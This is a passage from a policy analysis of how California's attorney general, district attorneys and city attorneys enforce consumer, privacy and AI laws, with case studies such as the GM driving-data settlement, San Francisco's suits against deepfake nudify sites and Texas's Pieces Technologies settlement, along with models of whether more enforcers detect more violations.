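Justice Leondra Kruger made a similar point in a concurrence that two colleagues joined. Kruger accepted Liu's reading of the statute but thought the ruling might well bring more statewide suits and more of the problems the attorney general had described. The concurrence focused on a gap in the statute. Parties to a UCL appeal must send the attorney general their briefs, but no comparable rule covers complaints in the trial courts, where most cases end. The attorney general can't supervise a lawsuit without knowing it exists. California's False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the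 government, has detailed procedures for coordinating state and local offices. Kruger suggested a simpler fix for the UCL, requiring any prosecutor who seeks money for violations outside the office's own territory to send the attorney general a copy of the complaint.

A year later, the California Legislature amended the UCL's enforcement sections through Senate Bill 461, but it did not add a notice requirement. The bill let county counsel sue under the UCL in counties with large cities, which in practice meant Los Angeles, San Diego and Santa Clara. It remains the latest amendment to the penalty section, *Business and Professions Code § 17206*.

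The court left several questions open, including whether a district attorney can sue over conduct entirely outside the county and how far one county's statewide judgment prevents other offices from suing over the same violations. The first question hardly matters for a chatbot or image generator sold throughout California, because it has customers in every county.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling also covers city attorneys and county counsel. Gibson Dunn, which defends companies in such cases, treats the question as unresolved because the attorney general doesn't supervise those offices as it does district attorneys. The San Francisco City Attorney read the decision as confirming the authority of city attorneys too. The statute's text favors San Francisco's reading, because the same sentence lists all of these offices and the phrase "each violation" applies to all of them. But the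 court answered the practical objections by pointing to the attorney general's supervision, and that answer is much weaker for a city attorney.

### What a county cannot promise

The Court of Appeal had relied on *People v. Hy-Lond Enterprises* (1979), in which a county tried to settle on behalf of the entire state. The Napa County district attorney had sued a nursing home operator with facilities in 12 counties. The company accepted an injunction and agreed to pay civil penalties. In return, the settlement made the Napa district attorney the only official who could enforce the injunction, released the company from liability for past wrongs, and protected it from future unfair competition suits over anything the injunction covered. It also purported to stop state agencies from suspending or revoking the company's license over the conduct in the complaint.

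The attorney general asked the court to set the judgment aside. The company objected that nobody could settle with confidence if another office might later undo the deal. The appeals court replied that the company should have known that a district attorney has no right to surrender the powers of the attorney general and other district attorneys. Liu found no conflict between that ruling and *Abbott*, where the parties hadn't settled and nobody had tried to limit what other offices could do.

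Under the two decisions, one county can demand penalties for violations throughout the state but can't guarantee that nobody else will sue. A careful company will therefore want the attorney general to join a settlement, or at least approve it, before it pays a large sum. The trial judge in *Abbott* predicted "more players in any kind of settlement". A county acting alone can't offer the finality that would justify a large payment, and this probably does more to discourage a race to settle than anything in the UCL itself.

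The state constitution also gives the attorney general "direct supervision" over every district attorney, and section 12550 of the Government Code lets the attorney general "take full charge" of an investigation or prosecution when the public interest requires it. The California Supreme Court has explained that the state's antitrust statute expressly applies these powers to any antitrust case a district attorney brings. The UCL has no such clause, but Liu concluded that the powers apply anyway and called the attorney general's office "the ultimate locus of control and accountability" for UCL cases.

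That may overstate how much control the attorney general has in practice. A district attorney doesn't need the attorney general's consent to file, and the attorney general may learn of the case late or not at all. Taking a popular lawsuit away from an elected prosecutor would also hurt the attorney general politically.

### The General Motors settlement

In a brief in *Abbott*, the attorney general predicted that giving local prosecutors statewide authority would damage cooperation among prosecutors. But the state and four counties worked together on a major privacy case that ended in 2026.

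General Motors (GM) offers OnStar, a subscription service for its cars that can summon an ambulance or give directions. A feature called Smart Driver gave customers feedback on habits such as hard braking. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that, starting in 2020, GM sold data about hundreds of thousands of Californians to Verisk and LexisNexis, two data brokers that were developing driver ratings for car insurers. The data included names, addresses and driving behavior. LexisNexis also received GPS locations, which could reveal that someone had parked at a clinic or a church. GM's privacy notice stated that it did not sell such data.

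CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, asked GM about this in 2023 as part of a wider inquiry into connected cars. According to the complaint, GM told the agency about harmless disclosures, such as those to emergency responders, but left out the brokers. In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that automakers were sharing driving data with insurance companies, and GM announced it was halting the sales. The attorney general then opened a joint investigation with the district attorneys of Los Angeles, Napa, San Francisco and Sonoma counties, with help from CalPrivacy's enforcement staff.

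The offices filed their complaint on May 8, 2026, and announced a settlement the same day. The Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) made it binding four days later. GM has to:

- pay $12.75 million in civil penalties;
- stop selling Californians' driving data to consumer reporting agencies, including the two brokers, for five years unless customers consent;
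- delete the driving data it still holds within 180 days, with exceptions for uses such as safety research and litigation;
- ask the brokers to delete what they bought;
- get consent before most collection or disclosure of driving data, and let customers turn off precise location tracking where the car has the technology;
- run a privacy program for five years and send the enforcers annual reports on it for four.

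GM admitted no liability, and the court heard no evidence. The judgment therefore creates no precedent on the legal theories in the complaint.

One of those theories was new. Since 2023 the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has required "data minimization", which means that a business may collect, keep and share only the personal information reasonably necessary for a legitimate purpose. It can be technically hard to tell whether a company needs a particular piece of data, but the investigators found unusually clear evidence. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations, and LexisNexis received them but didn't use them in its driver ratings. The two brokers were building the same kind of product, and neither needed precise locations for it. California insurers also can't legally use driving data to set rates, which was the data's intended purpose.

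That insurance rule probably spared Californians from higher premiums, which is why public enforcement matters here. The prosecutors could sue GM under the UCL without proving a loss of money or property, but a customer would have had to prove one.

The penalty was the largest yet under the CCPA, nearly five times the $2.75 million that Disney agreed to pay in February 2026, according to Dupree and Bates (2026) in *California Reaches Record $12.75 Million CCPA Settlement with General Motors*. It was about 64 percent of the roughly $20 million that GM made from the data sales nationwide. The complaint doesn't give California's share of those sales. If it matched the state's share of the US population, about an eighth, GM earned some $2.5 million from Californians' data and paid about five times that in penalties. The legal maximum would be $500 million if GM committed one UCL violation for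 each of 200,000 customers, the lowest number that "hundreds of thousands" could mean. GM paid at most $64 per customer. About a month before the settlement, a CalPrivacy official warned that CCPA fines "could become a cost of doing business if they're not higher", as White reports in *California authorities announce largest CCPA fine to date*.

The Federal Trade Commission had already dealt with much of this conduct. Its order against GM, finalized in January 2026, also bans sales of driver data to consumer reporting agencies for five years but carries no penalty. California mainly added a penalty and the first use of the data minimization rule.

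The four district attorneys' contribution is less clear, because the attorney general could have brought every claim alone. They joined only the claims under the UCL and the false advertising law, leaving the CCPA claims to the attorney general. This avoided the disputed question of whether a district attorney can use the UCL to enforce the CCPA.

None of the offices seems to have discovered the sales. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), the press release on the settlement, traces the joint investigation to the newspaper report. LAist reports that Los Angeles District Attorney Nathan Hochman said at the press conference that the case had started when one person requested a report from a data company and found location data in it. CalPrivacy had asked GM the right question before the newspaper story appeared and, if the complaint is correct, got a misleading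 answer. More offices sending the same questionnaire might have got the same answer.

The clearest local contribution was staff. Apart from the elected officials, the complaint names six lawyers from the district attorneys' offices and three from the attorney general's. It doesn't show how many hours each of them worked, but privacy cases against a company of GM's size take a lot of reading, and the investigation lasted about two years. The district attorneys will also receive GM's privacy assessments, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026), so more people will be able to notice any lapses by the company.

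*Abbott* may also have encouraged the attorney general to include the four local offices in the GM case, since any of them could have sued GM alone for deceptive statements and sought statewide penalties. The UCL has no formula for dividing the money when state and local offices sue together, so they also have to negotiate the split. The GM case is evidence against the prediction that cooperation would collapse, but one success can't show how often offices fail to agree.

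### Local cases about AI

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu brought the state's best-known local AI case, suing the owners of 16 heavily visited websites that use AI to turn ordinary photos of women and girls into fake nude images. His office's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) names the plaintiff as the People of the State of California, "acting by and through" Chiu. The claims under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) rest partly on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography.

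Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that two senior litigators in his office, both mothers of teenage daughters, had asked to investigate after reading an article about girls victimized by the images. He was surprised that nobody else had pursued the sites. This is a fairly direct example of what supporters of shared enforcement hope for, because an office with no special responsibility for AI acted on a harm that larger offices had not addressed.

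Winning has been slow because many of the defendants are abroad or hid their identities. Fortune (2024) reported that the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn predicted an "uphill battle" when the city filed the suit. But she said that if the owners ignored the case, the city could win by default and get orders affecting the companies that register domain names, host sites and process payments. Those orders could shut the sites down.

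Some of those companies helped without waiting for an order. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or blocked in California, partly because domain registrars had cooperated, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Briver LLC, the first defendant to settle, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites. By February 2026, a second defendant, Richard Tang, had settled and 11 sites had been closed. The City Attorney's office expected default judgments against at least three companies and was still trying to deliver the lawsuit to another defendant.

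The litigation has partly succeeded. Chiu said that 11 of the original 16 sites had closed "at least in California", but Mantzarlis reports that other sites continue to profit from the same business. The $100,000 penalty would barely pay for one lawyer for a year, so money doesn't explain why the city sued. A city attorney's statewide authority is still an open question, but it hasn't caused trouble, perhaps because defendants who never appear in court don't raise it. A defendant who does appear might raise it, along with free speech. According to *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025), legal experts told the Daily Journal that the litigation could prompt broader First Amendment challenges.

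In July 2026 Chiu's office sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 "nudify" apps, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). The letters aren't court orders, but California's 2025 deepfake law, AB 621, covers businesses that knowingly help such services operate, and a company that has received a list of the apps will find it hard to claim it didn't know about them. It is also much easier to pursue two companies with offices in California than anonymous owners overseas.

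Local prosecutors have brought few other cases related to AI. Target paid $5 million to settle a suit by San Diego County's district attorney over prices that allegedly depended on a customer's location, LAist reports. California's attorney general opened a broader investigation of such pricing in January 2026. Prosecutors outside California have used different powers against deepfakes. CBS News' *Manhattan district attorney announces AI crackdown with seizure of deepfake websites* describes the seizure of sites that used AI to imitate celebrities.

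In the San Francisco case, the product's advertising made its purpose obvious. One site encouraged users to skip taking a woman on dates and "just use" the site to get nude pictures of her. A prosecutor could prove what the site did by visiting it, without examining the model's training or testing. The California attorney general's own UCL suit against OpenAI, announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), depends on whether the company had adequate safeguards when it tested experimental models. No local office in California has yet brought a case of that kind.

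## Do more enforcers catch more violations?

San Francisco sued the "nudify" websites when larger offices had not, so an additional enforcer has made a difference at least once. How much extra offices add depends heavily on how they find out about violations. In a simple model, ten offices with separate sources catch more than six times as many violations as one office, while ten that rely on the same newspapers catch only twice as many. The data on state enforcement suggest that cases against small local businesses are more like the model with separate sources, and cases against large technology companies are more like the one with shared sources.

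### The company's calculation

Economists usually start from a model that Becker (1974) set out in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. The model covers tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary. For a company that cares only about its average profit, it comes down to one comparison. The company breaks the law if

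gain > probability of being caught × penalty

"Caught" here means that an enforcer wins or settles a case, since an office that suspects a company but never acts collects nothing.

Suppose a chatbot company would save $3 million by skipping safety tests that its website advertises, but would pay a $10 million penalty if caught. At a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the company skips the tests. At 65 percent, the expected penalty is $6.5 million, so it runs them.

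A legislature could also deter this company by raising the penalty above $30 million while leaving the probability at 10 percent. That would cost the government much less than opening new offices. But a startup with $5 million in the bank can't pay $30 million, and California judges have to consider a company's assets when they set penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability affects behavior more than a change in the punishment. He wrote that nearly every theory of crime predicts that a higher chance of conviction reduces offenses, but that the reduction could be substantial or negligible.

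The model fits deliberate violations best. A vendor that has never tested its hiring tool for bias may not know it is breaking the law, or be weighing a gain against a penalty. A higher chance of getting caught could still persuade it to test the tool.

### Separate sources and shared sources

Suppose that *n* offices each detect a given violation with probability *p*, and that one office's success tells you nothing about another's. The chance that all of them miss the violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one detects it is

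1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each office detects 10 percent of violations, ten offices together detect 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

Suppose instead that every office learns about violations from the press. Reporters uncover 20 percent of violations, and each office acts on half of the reports. A single office still detects 10 percent of violations, but *n* offices together detect only a fraction 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) of them.

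| Number of offices | Violations detected with separate sources | Violations detected with one shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 50 | 99% | 20% |

When offices share a source of reports, a second office helps because it may act on a report that the first one ignored. After about five offices, adding more gains almost nothing, because prosecutors can't act on the 80 percent of violations that no reporter finds. Engineers have the same problem with backup systems. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, explains that backups can't reduce the risk of total failure below the risk of an event that disables all of them together.

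Legislatures should therefore consider how a new office would learn of violations. If nine offices already rely on the press, a tenth that does the same raises the detection rate by 0.02 percentage points. A tenth office with its own source, such as a hotline for AI company employees, raises the rate by eight points if that source reveals one violation in ten.

The formula for separate sources applies to mistakes too. If each office has a 2 percent chance of wrongly suing a company that obeyed the law, the chance that at least one of ten independent offices will do so is 18 percent.

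It also assumes that each new office brings its own staff. If a legislature splits one office's budget among ten, and each of the ten detects 1 percent of violations, together they detect about 9.6 percent, slightly less than the original office did. The loss could be much larger for technical obligations, because an office that can't afford an engineer may miss every violation that takes an engineer to detect.

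Duplicate cases can deter companies even when they uncover nothing new. Suppose the ten offices are in different states and each can collect its own $10 million. With a shared source, the chatbot company has a 20 percent chance of exposure, but if it is exposed, five offices sue on average and it owes about $50 million. The expected total is $10 million, the same as with separate sources. The added penalties deter only a company that can pay them, and business groups attack this stacking as part of "swarm litigation". Duplicate cases also deter less when the offices are in the same state, because they may be seeking penalties for the same violations under the same law.

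### Backup offices that wait for each other

Political scientists debated duplicate agencies long before AI laws existed. Martin Landau defended them in his 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", when reformers generally treated overlap as waste. Landau described a flight with a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". On this view, an organization can be dependable without perfect parts. Backup parts are usually far cheaper than perfect ones, according to the procurement blog Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022).

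Landau's second argument is perhaps more relevant to AI. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. If only one office enforces a law and it brings no cases, nobody can easily tell whether companies are complying or the office is missing violations. A second office provides a comparison. Landau therefore wanted agencies to try competing strategies at the same time but separately, as in an experiment. For example, two offices could examine hiring models by different methods and see which method found more problems. Joint investigations save money but lose some of this benefit because all the offices rely on the same method.

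The airliner comparison works only if the parts fail for unrelated reasons. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), describes how legal scholars extended it to government programs. Food stamps and a tax credit for low-paid workers both relieve poverty, and one should still work if the other fails. Critics reply that overlapping programs waste money, are hard to coordinate and can undermine each other. Doran himself attributes the overlap to congressional committees protecting their jurisdictions, so redundancy arises mostly by accident. Legislators who add programs for that reason aren't checking whether the new program would fail at the same time as the old one. California's list of consumer enforcers also grew piecemeal, between the 1970s and 2021, and an office can be added to such a list without having any new way to find violations.

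Prosecutors decide whether to investigate. Ting (2003) modeled this kind of choice mathematically in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*. In the model, a political superior, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies may disagree with its goals, and they choose their own policies or how hard to work. Ting found that extra agencies can help when the existing ones don't share the superior's goals. They help less if even one agency roughly shares those goals, presumably because that agency will do the work anyway. Several agencies can even accomplish less than one if they leave the work to each other.

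A simpler game, the volunteer's dilemma, illustrates that last result. Suppose that stopping a violation is worth $1 million to every office, no matter which one stops it, and that an investigation costs $500,000. A single office always investigates. If two offices can't coordinate, then in the stable outcome where both behave alike, each investigates half the time, and a quarter of violations go uninvestigated. With ten offices, each investigates about 7 percent of the time, and 46 percent of violations go uninvestigated.

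Real prosecutors can agree on who will lead a case. They also have reasons to want a case for themselves, including publicity and, in California, penalty money that can pay for more consumer lawyers. Offices are therefore more likely to race each other for easy and lucrative cases than to wait for another office to act. They are most likely to wait when a case is expensive, uncertain and unlikely to bring in much money, as many of the first cases about technical obligations will probably be.

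Ting also found that duplicate agencies can be unnecessary if the superior can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. State legislatures sometimes move enforcement powers. Cox and colleagues note that Georgia moved enforcement of its consumer law from a separate agency to the attorney general in 2015. But most attorneys general are elected, and a legislature that wanted to punish one for inaction would have to find another office to take over the work.

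### Offices that stop enforcing

Rachel Barkow argues that state attorneys general also make enforcement harder for powerful interests to stop. The same arithmetic used for detection can illustrate this. Suppose an industry has a 30 percent chance of neutralizing any one office, by lobbying for a friendly appointment or a budget cut, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Its chance of neutralizing four offices is then less than 1 percent.

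Enforcement can fall quickly when one administration controls it. *Consumer Carnage*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted cases with fines of at least $5,000 at three federal consumer agencies. The agencies completed 133 such cases in President Obama's last two years and 84 in President Trump's first two, a drop of 37 percent. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the number fell from 24 in 2017 to 11 in 2018, after the administration took control of the agency. The count can't show how many of the cases that would have made up the difference deserved to be brought. Still, no single election could have changed all the state offices in the same way.

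Having many independent enforcers doesn't protect enforcement from every threat. A state legislature can weaken all of its enforcers at once by narrowing the law they share, and Congress can weaken enforcers in all fifty states by preempting state law. Independence also protects bad enforcement, because if one attorney general drops a weak legal theory, another can still pursue it.

### State consumer cases in 2014 and 2018

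Cox and colleagues set out to find every case under the general bans on unfair and deceptive practices that a state or federal enforcer resolved in 2014. Most states don't routinely post these cases online, so the researchers sent open-records requests to every state attorney general and five state consumer agencies, and all responded. They found 798 cases. States acting alone brought 671, federal agencies acting alone brought 104, and enforcers from different jurisdictions worked together on the other 23.

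The researchers then sorted the 51 states, counting the District of Columbia as one, by the number and type of cases they resolved and how often they led joint actions. The dollar figures in the table exclude default judgments and joint actions.

| Strategy | States | Typical pattern in 2014 | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcers | 9 | No more than three cases, all small | $0.1 million |
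| Low-volume | 9 | Two to five cases | $2.2 million |
| Low-volume plus | 4 | Two to ten cases, one worth over $1 million | $37.7 million |
| Outsourcers | 5 | Few cases, mostly against very large companies, often through outside lawyers | $53.2 million |
| Street cops | 6 | Many cases against individuals and tiny businesses | $1.2 million |
| Street cops plus | 5 | Many small cases and some large ones | $17.1 million |
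| Heavies | 9 | Many cases, including more against large companies | $113.8 million |
| Outliers | 4 | Nine to twelve cases, no common pattern | $7.3 million |

So 22 of the 51 states were in the three low-volume groups, which together resolved only about a tenth of the state cases. (The article's text gives the number as 25, but its list adds up to 22.) The District of Columbia, Kentucky, South Dakota and Tennessee resolved no cases. Size explains only part of the pattern. Virginia, the twelfth-largest state, was a non-enforcer, while Vermont, one of the smallest, was among the heavy enforcers. One year is a short period for an office that handles two or three cases, and some of these states may have looked busier in 2013 or 2015. Even so, when a law gives power to all fifty attorneys general, clearly not all of them will actively enforce it.

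Joint actions were just as uneven, with the nine heavies holding 48 percent of the leadership positions. The researchers wrote that other states may have contributed "nothing more than a signature", and a state that refused to sign could lose millions of dollars. This looks like the free riding in Ting's model, but it could also be a sensible division of labor, since fifty offices don't all need to read the same documents.

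California is the most puzzling state. Its attorney general has the largest office in the country and resolved only two cases, although one returned $28.4 million to consumers. District attorneys and city attorneys are especially active in California. The attorney general may have left the smaller cases to them and concentrated on large and multistate ones, three of which California helped to lead. If so, the local offices partly replaced state enforcement rather than only adding to it. But nobody can test this with the 2014 data, because the study didn't count cases by local offices.

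The study's relevance to AI also depends on the kinds of companies that states pursued. Just over half of the single-state cases were against only individuals, or against businesses with no more than six employees or less than $592,000 in annual revenue. About two-thirds of the business defendants whose location was known were in the enforcer's own state. In cases where the researchers could count the people who received compensation, the median number compensated was eight. An attorney general in Ohio probably hears about a small local business from Ohio residents, whose complaints never reach Oregon. The offices' sources are therefore fairly separate, and closing one office would probably let some local frauds go undetected.

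A leading AI company is much larger than most defendants in these cases. Only 47 of the 671 single-state cases, or 7 percent, included a company with more than 400 employees or more than about $166 million in revenue, and the six "street cop" states brought none of them. Those states' experience is valuable against a dishonest contractor, but it prepares them poorly for a case against a company with hundreds of lawyers and customers everywhere.

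Once enforcers brought a case, they almost never lost. Judges, juries or hearing officers decided 32 of the state and federal cases, and the enforcer won 31. Nearly all the rest ended in settlements or defaults. This could mean that enforcers are careful, that they avoid hard cases, or that companies settle cases they could have won. Whatever the reason, most unpunished violations must never become cases, because no office notices them or chooses to act.

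States followed substantially the same strategies in 2018, even though federal enforcement had weakened and many state offices had new leaders, budgets or powers. Case volumes rose among all states, not only among the six that had publicly promised to fill the gap in federal enforcement and taken concrete steps to do so, so those promises can't explain the whole increase. Compensation for consumers fell across all types of cases over the same period, even though there were more cases.

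### Privacy and algorithm cases from 2020 to 2024

Privacy cases are closer to AI than most consumer fraud cases are. Bernstein and Frascella collected them in *State Attorneys General & Privacy* (2025) for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that wants more enforcement. They went through the press releases of all 56 attorneys general from 2020 to 2024, recovered old web pages from the Internet Archive and asked a lawyer in each office what they had missed. They found 222 cases and settlements, including 66 on data breaches, 53 on online platforms, 48 on unwanted calls and texts, 34 on data privacy and 15 on antitrust.

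Only six cases were mainly about algorithms or automated systems. Pennsylvania acted against Equifax over a coding error that lowered people's credit scores. Vermont sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and Massachusetts brought actions against Buildium and Tenant Turner over tenant screening. Fifty attorneys general joined a case about an automated error at ACI, a payments company. The sixth case was against Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals.

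Five of the six cases came from a single attorney general. The other offices didn't notice the problem, had no power over it or left it alone, so these cases are some evidence that more enforcers catch more violations. Six cases in five years is very few, but the count depends partly on classification. Bernstein and Frascella classify suits over rent-setting software as antitrust and suits over social media feeds as platform cases. Most of the state AI laws now in force also took effect after 2024, and the two researchers had already seen more algorithm cases in 2025.

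In cases against large technology companies, many offices often responded to the same public source. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google kept tracking people's movements after they turned off a setting called Location History. Arizona sued in May 2020, four more attorneys general sued in January 2022, a group of 40 settled that November, and California filed its complaint and settlement in September 2023. Altogether, 51 attorneys general took part in eight cases about the practice the AP had reported.

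The later offices mostly improved the remedy and the evidence after the problem had already been detected. Arizona's $85 million settlement apparently didn't require Google to change its practices. Later settlements required Google to explain its tracking clearly, limit how long it keeps location data and make the data easier to delete. The investigations also revealed how confusing Google's settings were.

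Other investigations also followed disclosures by whistleblowers or the press. In October 2021, the whistleblower Frances Haugen testified to the Senate about Meta's internal research, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation of the company the next month. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023. California's investigation of General Motors also followed a press report. In January 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Madison Square Garden was using facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it, and New York's attorney general questioned the company later that month.

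These examples may exaggerate the importance of the press, because offices rarely announce what started an investigation and a famous news story is easier to trace than a confidential complaint. But offices are more likely to rely on public sources when they investigate AI companies, because customers can't notice a skipped safety test the way they can notice a false charge on a bank statement. An office far from the company has little chance of learning about the skipped test unless an employee, a researcher or a reporter reveals it.

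### What counts of cases cannot show

The number of cases can be the same whether extra enforcers catch many more violations or hardly any. Suppose companies commit 100 violations, and ten offices each detect ten of them and file a case for each one, making 100 cases in total. Those cases cover about 65 different violations if the offices use separate sources, but only about 20 if they use the shared source.

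Bernstein and Frascella partly correct for this by also counting similar cases against the same company as one, which reduces the total from 222 to 162. Platform cases fall the most, from 53 to 18, largely because 13 were against Meta over Instagram and 19 were against TikTok over addictive feeds. This count better measures how many practices the states challenged, but it still leaves out practices that nobody challenged.

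Case counts are also a poor guide to deterrence. If enforcement works, companies break the law less often and offices eventually have fewer cases to bring. A state with no cases might have an inactive attorney general or companies that comply with the law, and a rise in cases might reflect better detection or more violations. The 2014 study and the privacy dataset describe what enforcers did but don't measure how many violations occurred, so neither can show that an additional enforcer reduced violations.

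Researchers can sometimes estimate how many violations enforcers miss by checking how many of the same violations two enforcers find, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. If two offices with separate sources each find ten violations and have one in common, the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 1, or 100. But if both offices rely on the press, and reporters have uncovered only 20 of those 100 violations, the offices will have about five in common and the estimate will fall to 20. The researchers will then miss the other 80 too.

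A more convincing study would measure violations directly, before and after a new office gained the power to sue, and compare the results with places where enforcement stayed the same. Researchers could, for example, study California's 2021 law that let county counsel sue in three large counties. They would have to look at local businesses, because a company that sells a chatbot throughout the state faces the new enforcers no matter where a particular customer lives. They would also need evidence that doesn't depend on complaints or lawsuits, such as test purchases or inspections of randomly chosen companies. New York State auditors did something similar, though without random selection, when they rechecked companies that New York City had already reviewed under its law on hiring algorithms.

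## Can these offices judge technical violations?

An office that learns about a violation still has to prove it. Technical violations are easiest to prove when a company skipped a required step, such as testing a model for bias, because the missing records are most of the proof. The hardest cases are those where the company ran a test and the two sides disagree about whether it was any good. Texas and Massachusetts have settled cases about AI products without having to win that kind of argument in court. In New York City, an agency that had to judge the quality of companies' bias audits seems to have missed most of the problems.

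### What an investigator has to prove

| Duty | What anyone can check from outside | What takes internal records | What takes an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden label in AI-generated media | Whether files carry a label that the provider's tool can read | How many users the provider has | Whether a more durable label was feasible |
| Bias assessment of a decision model | Whether the company posted a required summary | Applicants' data, the model's scores and how staff used them | Whether the method was sound |
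| Frontier developer's safety plan | Whether the plan exists and covers the required topics | Test results, release decisions and incident logs | Whether the tests could have revealed the danger |

California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put a hidden label in the images their systems generate. A city attorney's investigator can test for the label with little more than an account, a laptop and the provider's own detection tool, and should keep the prompts and original files as evidence. If none of a few hundred test images carries the label, the case is nearly complete. The office may still have to demand user numbers from the provider, because the act covers only providers with more than a million monthly users.

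The act also requires a label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. If the label disappears when someone takes a screenshot, the investigator can demonstrate this in a minute, but the provider will answer that no other label would have survived either. The office then needs an expert who knows how competing labels work. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, expected California lawmakers to revisit the technical feasibility of these rules in 2026.

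Some other violations by technology companies are just as visible from outside. *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's Department of State brought a case against Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly claimed to be licensed psychiatrists. An investigator can prove that a chatbot makes such a claim by talking to it and saving the conversation. California's privacy case against Disney partly concerned a browser signal that tells companies not to sell a person's data. DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2026) describes how Disney applied the signal only to the device that sent it, even when the customer was logged in to an account used on several devices. An investigator with one account and two devices might have been able to suspect this, but would need company records to trace where the data went.

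A biased decision model is much harder to investigate, and the company's experts can dispute each step. The office needs each applicant's data, score and result, along with their race or sex. Federal rules bar lenders from asking about race for most loans other than mortgages, so analysts estimate it from surnames and neighborhoods and get some people wrong. If the analysts find a gap, the company will usually respond that the model measures something legitimate, such as the risk of default. Under the usual federal approach to disparate impact (a neutral practice that falls harder on one group), the office may then have to show that a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

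An investigator checking whether a frontier developer followed its safety plan should start by saving every published version, since the developer can change the plan. Suppose the developer promised in its plan to test each model for help with cyberattacks before release, and to delay any model that scores above a threshold. If it released a model on May 1 and first tested it on May 10, those two dates prove the violation. If the model scored just below the threshold, the office would have to show that the test was too weak, perhaps because the developer gave the model too little time or poor tools, and the plan may not specify how much time to allow. An employee who saw the decision could be the best witness, and California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

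### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

An office can avoid some of this work by asking the company for its evidence instead of running its own study. Under long-standing FTC doctrine, a company that makes an objective claim about a product must already have a reasonable basis for it. Taylor and colleagues, who represent companies before attorneys general, advise clients to substantiate claims about AI accuracy before making them.

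Texas brought an early case of this type. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, claiming in effect that the software almost never invented something dangerous. Four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data to get the summaries, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The attorney general alleged that the company's claims were false, misleading or deceptive under the state's UDAP law, and announced a settlement in September 2024.

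A rate that low is very hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take one doctor about 12 years of full-time work. Disproving the claim could take much less work. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 summaries would contain about three severe errors. At the advertised rate, a sample that size would have only a 3 percent chance of containing even one.

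The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as severe. A summary that lists a drug the patient stopped taking last year might be harmless or might lead to a dangerous interaction. Pieces itself said the industry lacked a system for classifying hallucinations by risk, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

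Texas announced that its investigation had found the metrics "likely inaccurate", but it didn't announce an error rate of its own. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its figures and said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court decided who was right, so the case is poor evidence that the office could have proved its allegation at trial.

The settlement cost Pieces no money. For five years, whenever the company advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must either explain what the metric means and how it calculated the number, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limits of its products and about ways of using them that could harm patients. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind the agreement as early as one year after it took effect.

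These terms fit the problem fairly well. A hospital that knows how Pieces defines "severe" can judge the number for itself, and Texas didn't have to choose a definition. But the hospitals were sophisticated buyers with doctors on staff. The same disclosure would be much less useful to a patient using a chatbot at home.

### Earnest Operations and its lending model

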